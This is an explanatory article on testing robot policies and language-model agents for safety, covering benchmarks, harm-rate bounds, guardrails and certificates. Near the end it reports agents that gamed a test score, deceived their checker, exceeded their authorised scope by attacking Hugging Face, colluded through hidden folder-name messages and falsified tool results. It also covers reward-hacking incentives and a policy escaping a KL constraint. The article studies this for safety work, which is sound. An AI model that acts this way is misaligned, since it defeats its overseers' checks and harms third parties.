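Tests should also measure how often a policy both succeeds and stays safe in the same run. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built the SafeLIBERO benchmark, which places everyday objects near a simulated robot arm's target or in its path. The robot policy π0.5 completed 57.8% of the tasks but avoided collisions in only 17.1% of runs. With a safety filter based on a barrier function, it completed 67.5% and avoided collisions in 68.9%. These two rates don't show how often the arm did both. With the filter, it could have done both in as few as 36.4% of runs, if the failures and collisions happened in different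 runs, or as many as 67.5%, if every successful run was free of collisions. *ShieldVLA* (2026) avoids the problem by counting a run as successful only if the machine reaches its goal without any safety violations. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports a safe-success rate on SafeLIBERO alongside the separate rates.

### How to count a collision

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Depending on the agent, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included contact with a wall or furniture. OmniNav reached the goal most often, in 67.5% of runs, but also had the highest share of successful runs with contact. Only about 29% of its runs reached the goal without contact, which ranks it fourth of the six.

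The simulator's settings greatly affected these results. Most tests let an agent slide along a wall after touching it. When Pham and colleagues made the simulator block any step that hit a wall, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and OmniNav's fell to 31.4%. The agents' earlier success had depended partly on sliding along walls.

Measured collision rates also depend on how collisions are detected. Some programs infer a collision when the agent fails to move, so they can miss collisions in which the agent slides. With sliding allowed, this test missed 77.7–87.6% of the runs in which the simulator had recorded contact. For one agent, it detected contact in 6.4% of successful runs, while the simulator recorded contact in 41.7%.

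A tester should also report the number of steps with contact and the number of separate collisions. Pham and colleagues added a guard that turns the agent away from obstacles. With sliding disabled, the guard cut OmniNav's contact steps from 18.7 to 7.1 per run but raised the number of separate collisions from 3.4 to 6.3, because it broke long pushes against one obstacle into several short touches. Neither number measures harm directly, since the simulator records no force or damage and has no moving people. For a real robot, the unsafe set might include any contact with a person but exclude a gentle brush against a curtain.

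### How much performance drops when conditions change

Many perturbation benchmarks build on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks from 2023. These benchmarks test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. LIBERO itself no longer distinguishes good models from very good ones. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists LIBERO scores from 97.1% to 98.6%.

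These scores are easier to reach than they look, because LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble its training scenes. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) describes a program that finds moments in the demonstrations similar to the current one and replays the recorded actions. The program succeeded in 91.7% of runs without any policy training.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. Models that had scored over 90% fell to 0% under some of these changes. When the researchers removed the target object, the arm still reached for where it had been. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm made almost the same movements. π0.5, the strongest of the three models they tested, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks after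 the objects were moved, while the other two scored zero.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 test tasks with seven kinds of change. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting pose cut success from about 95% to below 30% for some models. Rewritten instructions did much less damage, but the models may have been ignoring them. On one group of tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction at all, and when the researchers asked for a different object, it usually went for the original one. Because a policy can be stable under a change simply by ignoring the input, tests should include changes that ought to alter its behaviour as well as changes that ought not to.

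Results from 2026 are better on LIBERO-Plus, but newer benchmarks still show large gaps. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested the model ABot-M0 on LIBERO-Plus without training it on the changed scenes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) separates changes made before a run from changes made during it. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths and paired each disturbed run with a normal one.

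| Benchmark | Policies | Normal success | Success after changes | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | ABot-M0 only | 96.8% | 80.0% | 17 |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, before the run | 17 | 63.8–98.5% | 33.9–71.2% | 25–42 |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, during the run | 17 | 63.8–98.5% | 35.3–81.8% | 17–33 |
| LIBERO-MOR | 7 | 79.0–97.0% | 39.7–62.7% | 34–45 |

The gap is even wider on the older LIBERO-PRO. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports that a model scoring 88.5% on ordinary LIBERO averages 36.0% on LIBERO-PRO. The paper's training method raises these scores to 90.8% and 40.5%.

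An average over many kinds of change depends on which kinds the benchmark's designers chose. Ten of the 22 disturbances in LIBERO-MOR affect the camera images, which favors policies with robust vision. The average can also hide a complete failure. OpenVLA-OFT kept about half of its normal success rate overall, but only 0.4% of it when the instruction contained distracting text. Separate results for each kind of change are therefore more useful. For example, *JevVLA* (2026) reports 80.2% on LIBERO-Plus overall, but 87.9% under changed lighting and 65.6% from changed starting poses. In *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), the loss on LIBERO-Plus also varied by task group, from 14.9 to 23.0 percentage points.

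The strength of a disturbance also affects the result. In tests by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success under mild motion blur, 36% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur. A test at only one strength could have led to very different conclusions about blur, depending on the strength chosen.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested ways to recover after a change during the run. Pausing raised the average success of four policies by 19 to 28 percentage points but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16. Replaying actions from an undisturbed run made all five policies worse on average. A recovery rule that helps one policy may therefore harm another, so a designer has to test the rule with the policy that will use it.

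π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time with one change made before the run and 92.5% with another. With both changes, it succeeded only 12.5% of the time, although the rate would have been at least 62.5% if the combination had caused only the failures that each change causes alone. This suggests that the changes interact, but all five policies scored between 9% and 13% on this combination, about what they would score by succeeding at only one of the eight test tasks. The combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any policy. Benchmark designers need to show that a good controller could still succeed before attributing the failures to the policy.

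Unforeseen events that change a robot's priorities remain the least tested kind. LIBERO-Pro2.0 and LIBERO-MOR both keep the original task goal, so neither tests whether a robot would abandon its task because of a fire alarm or a failing battery.

### What a number of harmless runs can show

If the true harm rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

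p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 60 independent runs without harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of harm per run is 4.9%. A robot that hurts someone in one of every 100 runs on average would still have about a 55% chance of completing all 60 without hurting anyone.

| Harmless runs | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Bounding the rate of harmful runs at 0.1% takes 2,995 runs if none are harmful and about 4,740 if one is. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance, because restarting the count after every accident will eventually produce 60 harmless runs in a row with almost any robot.

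When harm does occur, a confidence interval is more informative than the rate alone. For the 12 harmful runs in 100 at the start of this section, the Wilson confidence interval is about 7% to 20%. Comparing two policies takes fewer runs if both face the same starting states and random draws. In one such comparison by Pham and colleagues, the guard turned 173 failures into successes and 46 successes into failures over 1,839 runs, a net gain of 6.9 percentage points.

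The bound also applies to one trained network rather than to the method that produced it. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained a simulated car several times with the same method and tested each network in 20 runs. After the longer training, three networks that differed only in their random seed had a very high safety cost in 5%, 0% and 15% of their runs. Part of this spread is luck, since a network with a true rate of 7.5% would have about a one in five chance of having no such runs in 20. A paper that reported only the second network would have made the method look much safer than it is.

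None of these bounds covers events outside the tested distribution. For example, a robot might complete 2,995 test runs without causing harm in a building where nobody pushes it. If people push it on 1% of trips in use, and half of those trips end in harm, pushes alone cause harm on 0.5% of trips, five times the 0.1% bound.

Testing each kind of event separately helps when its frequency is known. Suppose pushes occur on 2% of trips. If 60 test runs with a push all end without harm, the tester can be 95% confident that the harm rate on such trips is at most 4.9%, so pushes add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the overall harm rate. It would take thousands of ordinary trips to include that many pushes. Several such bounds may not all hold at once, so a tester with four kinds of event can require 98.75% confidence for each, which keeps the joint confidence at 95% or more. The bound from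 60 harmless runs then rises to 7.0%. This method cannot cover events that nobody has thought of, because their frequency is unknown.

### Searching for failures

Random tests are a poor way to find rare failures. If 0.1% of conditions cause a crash, 1,000 random runs have a 37% chance of missing all of them. Adversarial testing searches for failures deliberately. The tester lists what may vary, such as the load or the time and strength of a push, and sets plausible limits. A simulator runs the policy and returns the smallest safety margin reached. An optimiser then chooses new conditions to reduce that margin, and the search repeats until the margin is negative or the testing budget runs out.

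The margin is what makes this efficient, because it shows which harmless runs were nearly harmful. Consider a robot that somebody pushes once, at time t during a ten-second run, and suppose its closest distance to a wall in metres is

0.1·|t − 6.3| − 0.001

The robot hits the wall only if the push comes within 0.01 seconds of t = 6.3. A hundred random push times have an 82% chance of missing this window. Eleven evenly spaced push times also miss it, but the robot comes closest to the wall, about 3 centimetres away, when pushed at t = 6. A search between 5 and 7 seconds then finds the collision in about a dozen more runs.

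Real margins often have many local minima, so the optimiser has to start from many different conditions and may still miss the worst one. A search that finds no failure is evidence but not proof of safety, and the strength of that evidence depends on the optimiser as well as the policy. The search also cannot measure how often failures would happen, because it does not sample conditions at random. For the same reason, the tester cannot mix its runs with random ones to estimate a harm rate.

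Tests against a typical opponent can miss many failures that a search finds. In Hsu and colleagues' two-car game, for instance, a search over the pursuer's actions turned a third of the evading car's sampled wins into losses. The moving obstacles that *Your Model Already Knows* calls adversarial follow a straight line for 1.5 seconds. They are a harder test than fixed obstacles but may be far from the worst case.

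Some failures that a search finds will be unavoidable, such as a crash on ice that no controller could prevent, and others will result from simulator errors. The tester should check whether any known controller avoids failure in the same conditions, and try to reproduce the most important failures on the real machine with soft obstacles or at low speed. The failures that remain after these checks make good training data, but the retrained policy needs a new search because fixing one weakness can create another.

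### Proving a condition for a neural network

Formal verification covers every state in a region, including the states between test points. The box-splitting method from the first section is easiest to follow on a small example. The system ẋ = x + u drifts away from zero if left alone, and a tiny neural network controls it with

u = −2·max(0, x) + 2·max(0, −x)

With V = x², the program has to show that V̇ = 2x(x + u) is negative. It starts with a box of states, say x from 0.5 to 1. Over this box, u lies between −2 and −1, so x + u lies between −1.5 and 0. This gives an upper bound of 0 on V̇, which does not prove that V̇ is negative. The true V̇ is at most −0.5 here. The bound is loose because it combines x = 1 with u = −1, the network's output at x = 0.5.

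The program then splits the box. From 0.5 to 0.75, the same calculation gives V̇ ≤ −0.25, and from 0.75 to 1 it gives V̇ ≤ −0.75. Both bounds are negative, so V falls everywhere in the original box.

No such box can include the goal. In this example, a box from a to b passes only if b is less than 2a, so boxes closer to zero have to be smaller. Seven boxes cover the range from 0.01 to 1, and seven more cover the negative side. Positions within 0.01 of zero need a separate argument, unless the goal set already contains them all. The proof also has to rule out trajectories that leave the checked region.

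A barrier function h must be negative throughout the unsafe set and non-negative at every permitted starting state. Wherever h is non-negative, the network's action must also satisfy ḣ ≥ −αh. If any of these three checks fails in some state, the designer can add that state to the training data, retrain and run the program again.

The number of boxes limits how many state variables a machine can have before the proof becomes impractical. With ten intervals per variable, the cart and pole needs 10,000 boxes for its four state variables, and a quadrotor model with twelve needs a trillion. Real programs compute tighter bounds and split only the boxes that need it, but the number of boxes still grows rapidly as variables are added. Published proofs for neural Lyapunov and barrier functions mostly concern simulated machines with a handful of state variables, and quadrotors are among the larger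 examples. The number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a proof for a small region or a small network can be much easier. This kind of convergence proof is far out of reach for robot policies that process camera images, partly because nobody has an exact equation for the images the camera will produce.

Some methods do not need the equations of motion. Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, construct a policy with a guarantee from recorded movements. They assume known limits on the noise and on how strongly the next state depends on the current one. Suppose a machine moved from 1.0 to 0.80 and from 1.2 to 0.96 under the same action, the noise is at most 0.05 either way, and a difference in the current state changes the noise-free next state by at most 1.2 times as much. From 1.1, the noise-free next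 state must then lie between 0.79 and 0.97, and the actual one between 0.74 and 1.02. More data can only narrow the range. But if the machine hits something at 1.1 and stops there, the limit of 1.2 is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

A robot can still collide with obstacles when its safety proof is correct. Hu and colleagues prove that their robot's hand will not hit the obstacle, provided that the system perceives the obstacle correctly and encloses it completely. With the filter on, 31.1% of runs still included a collision. The researchers trace most of these to perception errors, such as misidentifying an obstacle or underestimating its size, and some to parts of the arm that the theorem does not cover. On a physical machine, delays, wear and mistakes in the unsafe set can also make a proof's assumptions false. Ordinary trials are therefore still necessary, and they should concentrate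 on those assumptions.

### A test plan that holds out whole kinds of event

A policy can learn the disturbances in a benchmark without learning to handle disturbances in general. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 runs with the kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, and its score on that benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The extra training did not improve its scores on *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, where other people chose the changes. It scored 59.2% for changes before the run and 63.8% for changes during it, compared with 59.3% and 64.3% without the extra training.

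Holding out individual runs, or even individual tasks, would not have revealed this. The designer has to keep whole kinds of event out of training. For the delivery robot, the division might be:

| Kind of event | Use |
|---|---|
| Pushes and changed loads | Training |
| Blocked corridors | Choosing settings, including alarm thresholds |
| A failing motor and a cancelled delivery | Final test only |

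Stronger pushes are worth testing too, but they would not count as a new kind of event. Because the choice of held-out events is partly luck, the designer can also train several versions of the policy, each without one kind of event, and test each version on the kind it missed. This gives a better idea of how well the training method prepares policies for surprises. The final test is still needed, because the designer will have seen all of those events while developing the method.

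Before the final test, the designer should write down the number of runs and the results that would count as a pass. Both can differ between familiar and held-out events. On familiar events, the robot might have to deliver on 80% of trips. When a motor is failing, it may be enough for the robot to stop safely and call for help, so the harm rate matters more than the delivery rate. Sixty harmless runs for each held-out kind would show, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate for that kind is at most 4.9%. If that bound is too high, the designer needs more runs or a slower robot.

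The designer runs adversarial search and formal verification before the final test, since both are likely to lead to changes in the policy. The final test covers each held-out kind of event, alone and combined with familiar events, first in simulation and then on the real machine, and the designer records every takeover. If the designer changes the policy because of the results, a held-out event such as a failing motor is no longer unforeseen, and the next version needs a different one for its final test.

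## Applying these methods to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, for example to read files, run code or buy things. At each step, the model receives the conversation so far, including the results of earlier calls, and returns the next message or call. This makes it a policy in the same sense as a network that steers a cart. The other terms carry over too:

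| Control term | Meaning for an agent | Example: clearing old files from a server |
|---|---|---|
| State | The conversation and the computer environment | The request, the files and the agent's permissions |
| Action | A message or tool call | Delete this folder |
| Unsafe set | Harmful outcomes and acts outside the authorised scope | A needed file is gone, or the agent has used somebody else's password |
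| Convergence | The agent finishes the task or hands it back | The old files are gone, or the agent has reported that it lacks permission |

Some tasks are impossible, so handing a task back has to count as convergence, but a task-success reward gives no points for it. Suppose the agent scores 1 point for finishing, r for handing the task back and 0 for failing. If its chance of finishing is p, it should try only if p is greater than r. With r = 0, it never gains by handing a task back, even when it is very unlikely to finish.

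If the agent can also cheat, with a chance q of passing undetected, cheating on an impossible task scores higher on average than an honest report whenever q is greater than r, the honest report's score. A penalty c for detected cheating lowers the average score for cheating to q − (1 − q)c. With q = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the honest report scores higher once c exceeds about 0.29.

### Guardrails that look ahead

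A typical guardrail for a language model classifies each proposed output and blocks the unsafe ones. Blocking doesn't help if doing nothing is dangerous, and checking each output on its own can miss harm that occurs several steps later.

Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of $50 and a cart with six items at $20 and four at $5, or $140 in total. It may remove up to five items before checkout. Removing five of the $20 items leaves $40. If the agent removes a $5 item first, the removal looks harmless because it lowers the bill, but the lowest total the agent can still reach is $55, which is over budget.

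Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore treat the guardrail as a control problem. The designer chooses a margin ℓ that is negative in the unsafe set, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the budget minus the cart total. Training in a simulator then estimates the lowest margin the agent will reach if it takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

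Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max over next actions a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

Here z is the model's internal representation of the text so far, and s′ and z′ are the values of s and z after the action. The equation is the discounted reach-avoid equation of Hsu and colleagues without the goal and with the signs reversed. In the shop example, only the margin at checkout should count, because a cart that starts over budget would otherwise count as a failure from the start.

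The guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with about a billion parameters. It allows the agent's proposed action if Q is positive and otherwise replaces it with a safer one. When the replacement is free text, ReGuard adds β times the safety value to the base model's score for each possible next word, which keeps the text fluent. For example, suppose the base model scores "right" 1 point higher than "left", but the safety value of "left" is 1.5 higher. With β = 2, "left" ends up 2 points ahead, so under standard sampling the odds are e² to 1, or about 7 to 1, in its favour.

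In the main test, the controller steered a simulated car past obstacles, using only a written description of the scene:

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that receives the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on another model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

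ReGuard came fairly close to the guardrail with perfect information. The general-purpose models had no training for the task, and GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

ReGuard's monitor missed many unsafe actions. It correctly passed 99% of the actions from which ReGuard's recovery policy could stay safe, but flagged only 56% of those from which the policy could not. The discount may contribute to this, since in problems without a goal it can make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable.

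ReGuard also protected other language models without retraining or access to their weights, and it gave the highest success rate for every model. A guardrail that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash had the lowest failure rate, because it ended the simulation when it raised an alarm. Models with this guardrail reached the goal no more often than unprotected models.

Adding a good recovery policy to this short-sighted monitor did not help much. One such policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it was in control for the whole run, but it added little as a backup because the monitor raised the alarm too late. Pandya and colleagues avoid this by training the monitor and the recovery policy together, so that the monitor raises the alarm while the policy can still recover.

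The evidence outside driving is thinner. In the shopping test, ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight carts within budget, while three smaller models kept four or five. In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver and raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, or from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver listened only to urgent advice. But the researchers supplied the correct steering action in the prompt, so this test measured how well ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could choose the right action.

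### A certified limit on harm

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses logs instead of the simulator that ReGuard needs. It also proves an upper limit on the probability of harm, whereas ReGuard has no proof. An engineer reduces the transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory. A filter then lists the types of tool call that the agent may make in each situation. The agent can always call HALT, which hands control to a person.

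A program counts how often each call led to each outcome in the logs, then allows for error. The observed frequencies may understate the probability of harm by up to half of

√((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ))

where n is the number of logged uses of the call, k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of situation-call pairs and δ is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. The program then finds the highest probability of harm that any agent could cause within a fixed number of permitted calls. The limit therefore stays valid when a company replaces the model.

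The certificate can be very conservative. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and 1,000 logged uses did no harm. With R = 10 and δ = 0.05, the certificate still allows for a 5.5% chance of harm per call, or 43% over ten calls. The testing section's rule for harmless runs would give about 0.5% per call at the same confidence, so much of the conservatism comes from the inequality rather than a shortage of data.

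Seven controllers, six of them built on open-weights language models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes with the filter in place. In a file-system test, the filter also handled a hazard that was absent from the logs, while a method that relied on the observed frequencies certified safety and then failed. This protection is useful against one kind of unforeseen event, but the engineer must still list every possible outcome of a call, and the proof fails if one is missing. The certificate also covers only safety, so a filter that permits only HALT would pass.

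Other recent work applies barrier functions to language models. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes filters that correct a model's commands before a physical machine carries them out. Here the state and the unsafe set are physical, so the earlier methods apply almost unchanged.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) instead applies the barrier condition to the network's internal states while it generates text. A trained classifier labels these states safe or unsafe, and the method steers the network away from the unsafe ones. Any guarantee therefore applies only to the classifier's labels, which may be wrong about the consequences of the text.

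### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often train a language model to imitate human text, then improve it by reinforcement learning while penalising departures from the imitator. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained policy's behaviour, of

ln(probability under the trained policy / probability under the imitator)

If the trained policy always takes an action that the imitator takes once in 1,000 times, its KL divergence from the imitator is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the imitator would never take the action, the divergence is infinite, so no finite limit on it permits the action.

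*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection can fail in novel situations. A trusted person might never take some harmful action, but an imitator without data on the situation has to give that action some probability, which the trained policy can exploit.

The proof concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every possible program by its length, so that each extra bit halves a program's weight. For any program that predicts the trusted person well, a second program can behave identically until an unprecedented event, then switch to maximising reward. Both programs fit the past data equally well. If the switch takes 30 extra bits to write, the imitator gives the second program at least 2⁻³⁰ of the weight. Adopting that program's behaviour then adds at most 30 × ln 2, or about 21 nats, to the trained policy's total divergence from the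 imitator, however long the new behaviour lasts.

More training data barely helps. It makes the simplest unprecedented event more complex to describe, which increases the penalty for the switch, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The reward is imperfect, so behaviour that earns nearly the maximum is harmful.
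- The agent is capable enough to find such behaviour.
- Both the behaviour and the event that triggers it have short descriptions.
- The imitator reasons like the ideal one, which no computer can run.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence.

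With a budget of 10 nats, the agent still fell silent much of the time. The language model GPT-3.5 preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. A 10-nat budget lets the agent do in every conversation something that the imitator would do in only about one in 22,000.

This supports the claim that a policy can secure a lasting change of behaviour with one early sacrifice. It does not test the whole argument, because silence did no serious harm and is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The sample was also small, as the researchers trained seven agents and discarded one that had not learned to earn much reward.

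Cohen and colleagues accept that the main limitation of their negative result is that real networks are not ideal imitators. They answer that the ideal represents very careful, open-minded prediction, so better predictors may move towards the problem. Setting a much smaller budget is another option, but it would give up most of the improvement that reinforcement learning offers. Limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because the only actions to become more likely would be those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the imitator is perfect.

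One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator takes the first action 60% of the time, takes the second 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 10%. An action that the person would never take then gets zero probability, provided the true model is among the plausible ones. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model.

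### Agents that pursued a test score

An incident in July 2026 shows what can happen when capable agents face tasks they cannot complete. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can exploit a specified software weakness. The main evidence on their behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

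Around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages were among those 198.

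The agents' reasoning centred on the score. METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scoring program. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but assumed that scoring would include a check of their transcripts and that answers obtained this way would be rejected. The attack grew out of their efforts to deceive whoever or whatever did the checking. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

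Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their authorised scope. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back from particular steps, and one declined to take part. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did so.

OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that most were looking for information about the scorer. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing score by means the testers had ruled out. METR's classifications are uncertain because its team relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on one of the two models involved.

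The role of training is less clear. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that some had rewarded shortcuts. One agent, asked to recreate a program, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. In a run that contributed to the main model, unauthorised probing of the computer environment became more common as training went on. METR did not check these observations.

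This training plausibly caused the behaviour in July, but that is inferred, as neither report describes training the same model without those rewards and repeating the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigations to answer several questions, including whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs. If OpenAI's account is right, the case differs from goal misgeneralisation because the reward itself was wrong on some tasks.

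### Where the analogy weakens

There is no agreed measure of how close a language-model agent is to acting outside its scope, whereas a robot's distance from a wall and the amount left in a shopping budget are easy to define. Finding a password, testing it and sharing it are increasingly serious, but there is no common unit for measuring the differences between them. A designer can use yes-or-no rules instead, which work in a filter like Baheri and Wei's but can't show during training that an agent came close to breaking one.

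Models of the dynamics are also much weaker for language-model agents. A few equations describe a cart well, but an agent's tools connect it to people, companies and other programs. In the July incident, agents communicated by creating folders with messages in the names. An engineer listing the possible outcomes of using a software service could easily have left this out, and any certificate based on that list would have been invalid.

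An agent can also interfere with its monitor, whereas a learned policy for a cart does not normally rewrite the readings its safety filter receives. METR found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small tests of the technique. An agent's safety filter therefore has to run somewhere the agent cannot reach and use records the agent cannot change.

Test results are harder to interpret too. The bound from a series of harmless runs relies on the runs being independent, and they no longer were once the agents began sharing discoveries. An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. The July agents reasoned at length about how a scorer would judge them, so they might not behave as well without a visible scorer.

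OpenAI reports that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure on ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the same test uses the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. This is encouraging for those products, but it means that a harm rate measured in one setting may be badly wrong for another. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky tool calls, on recordings of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, though recordings cannot show what the agents would have tried next if the reviewer had blocked them.
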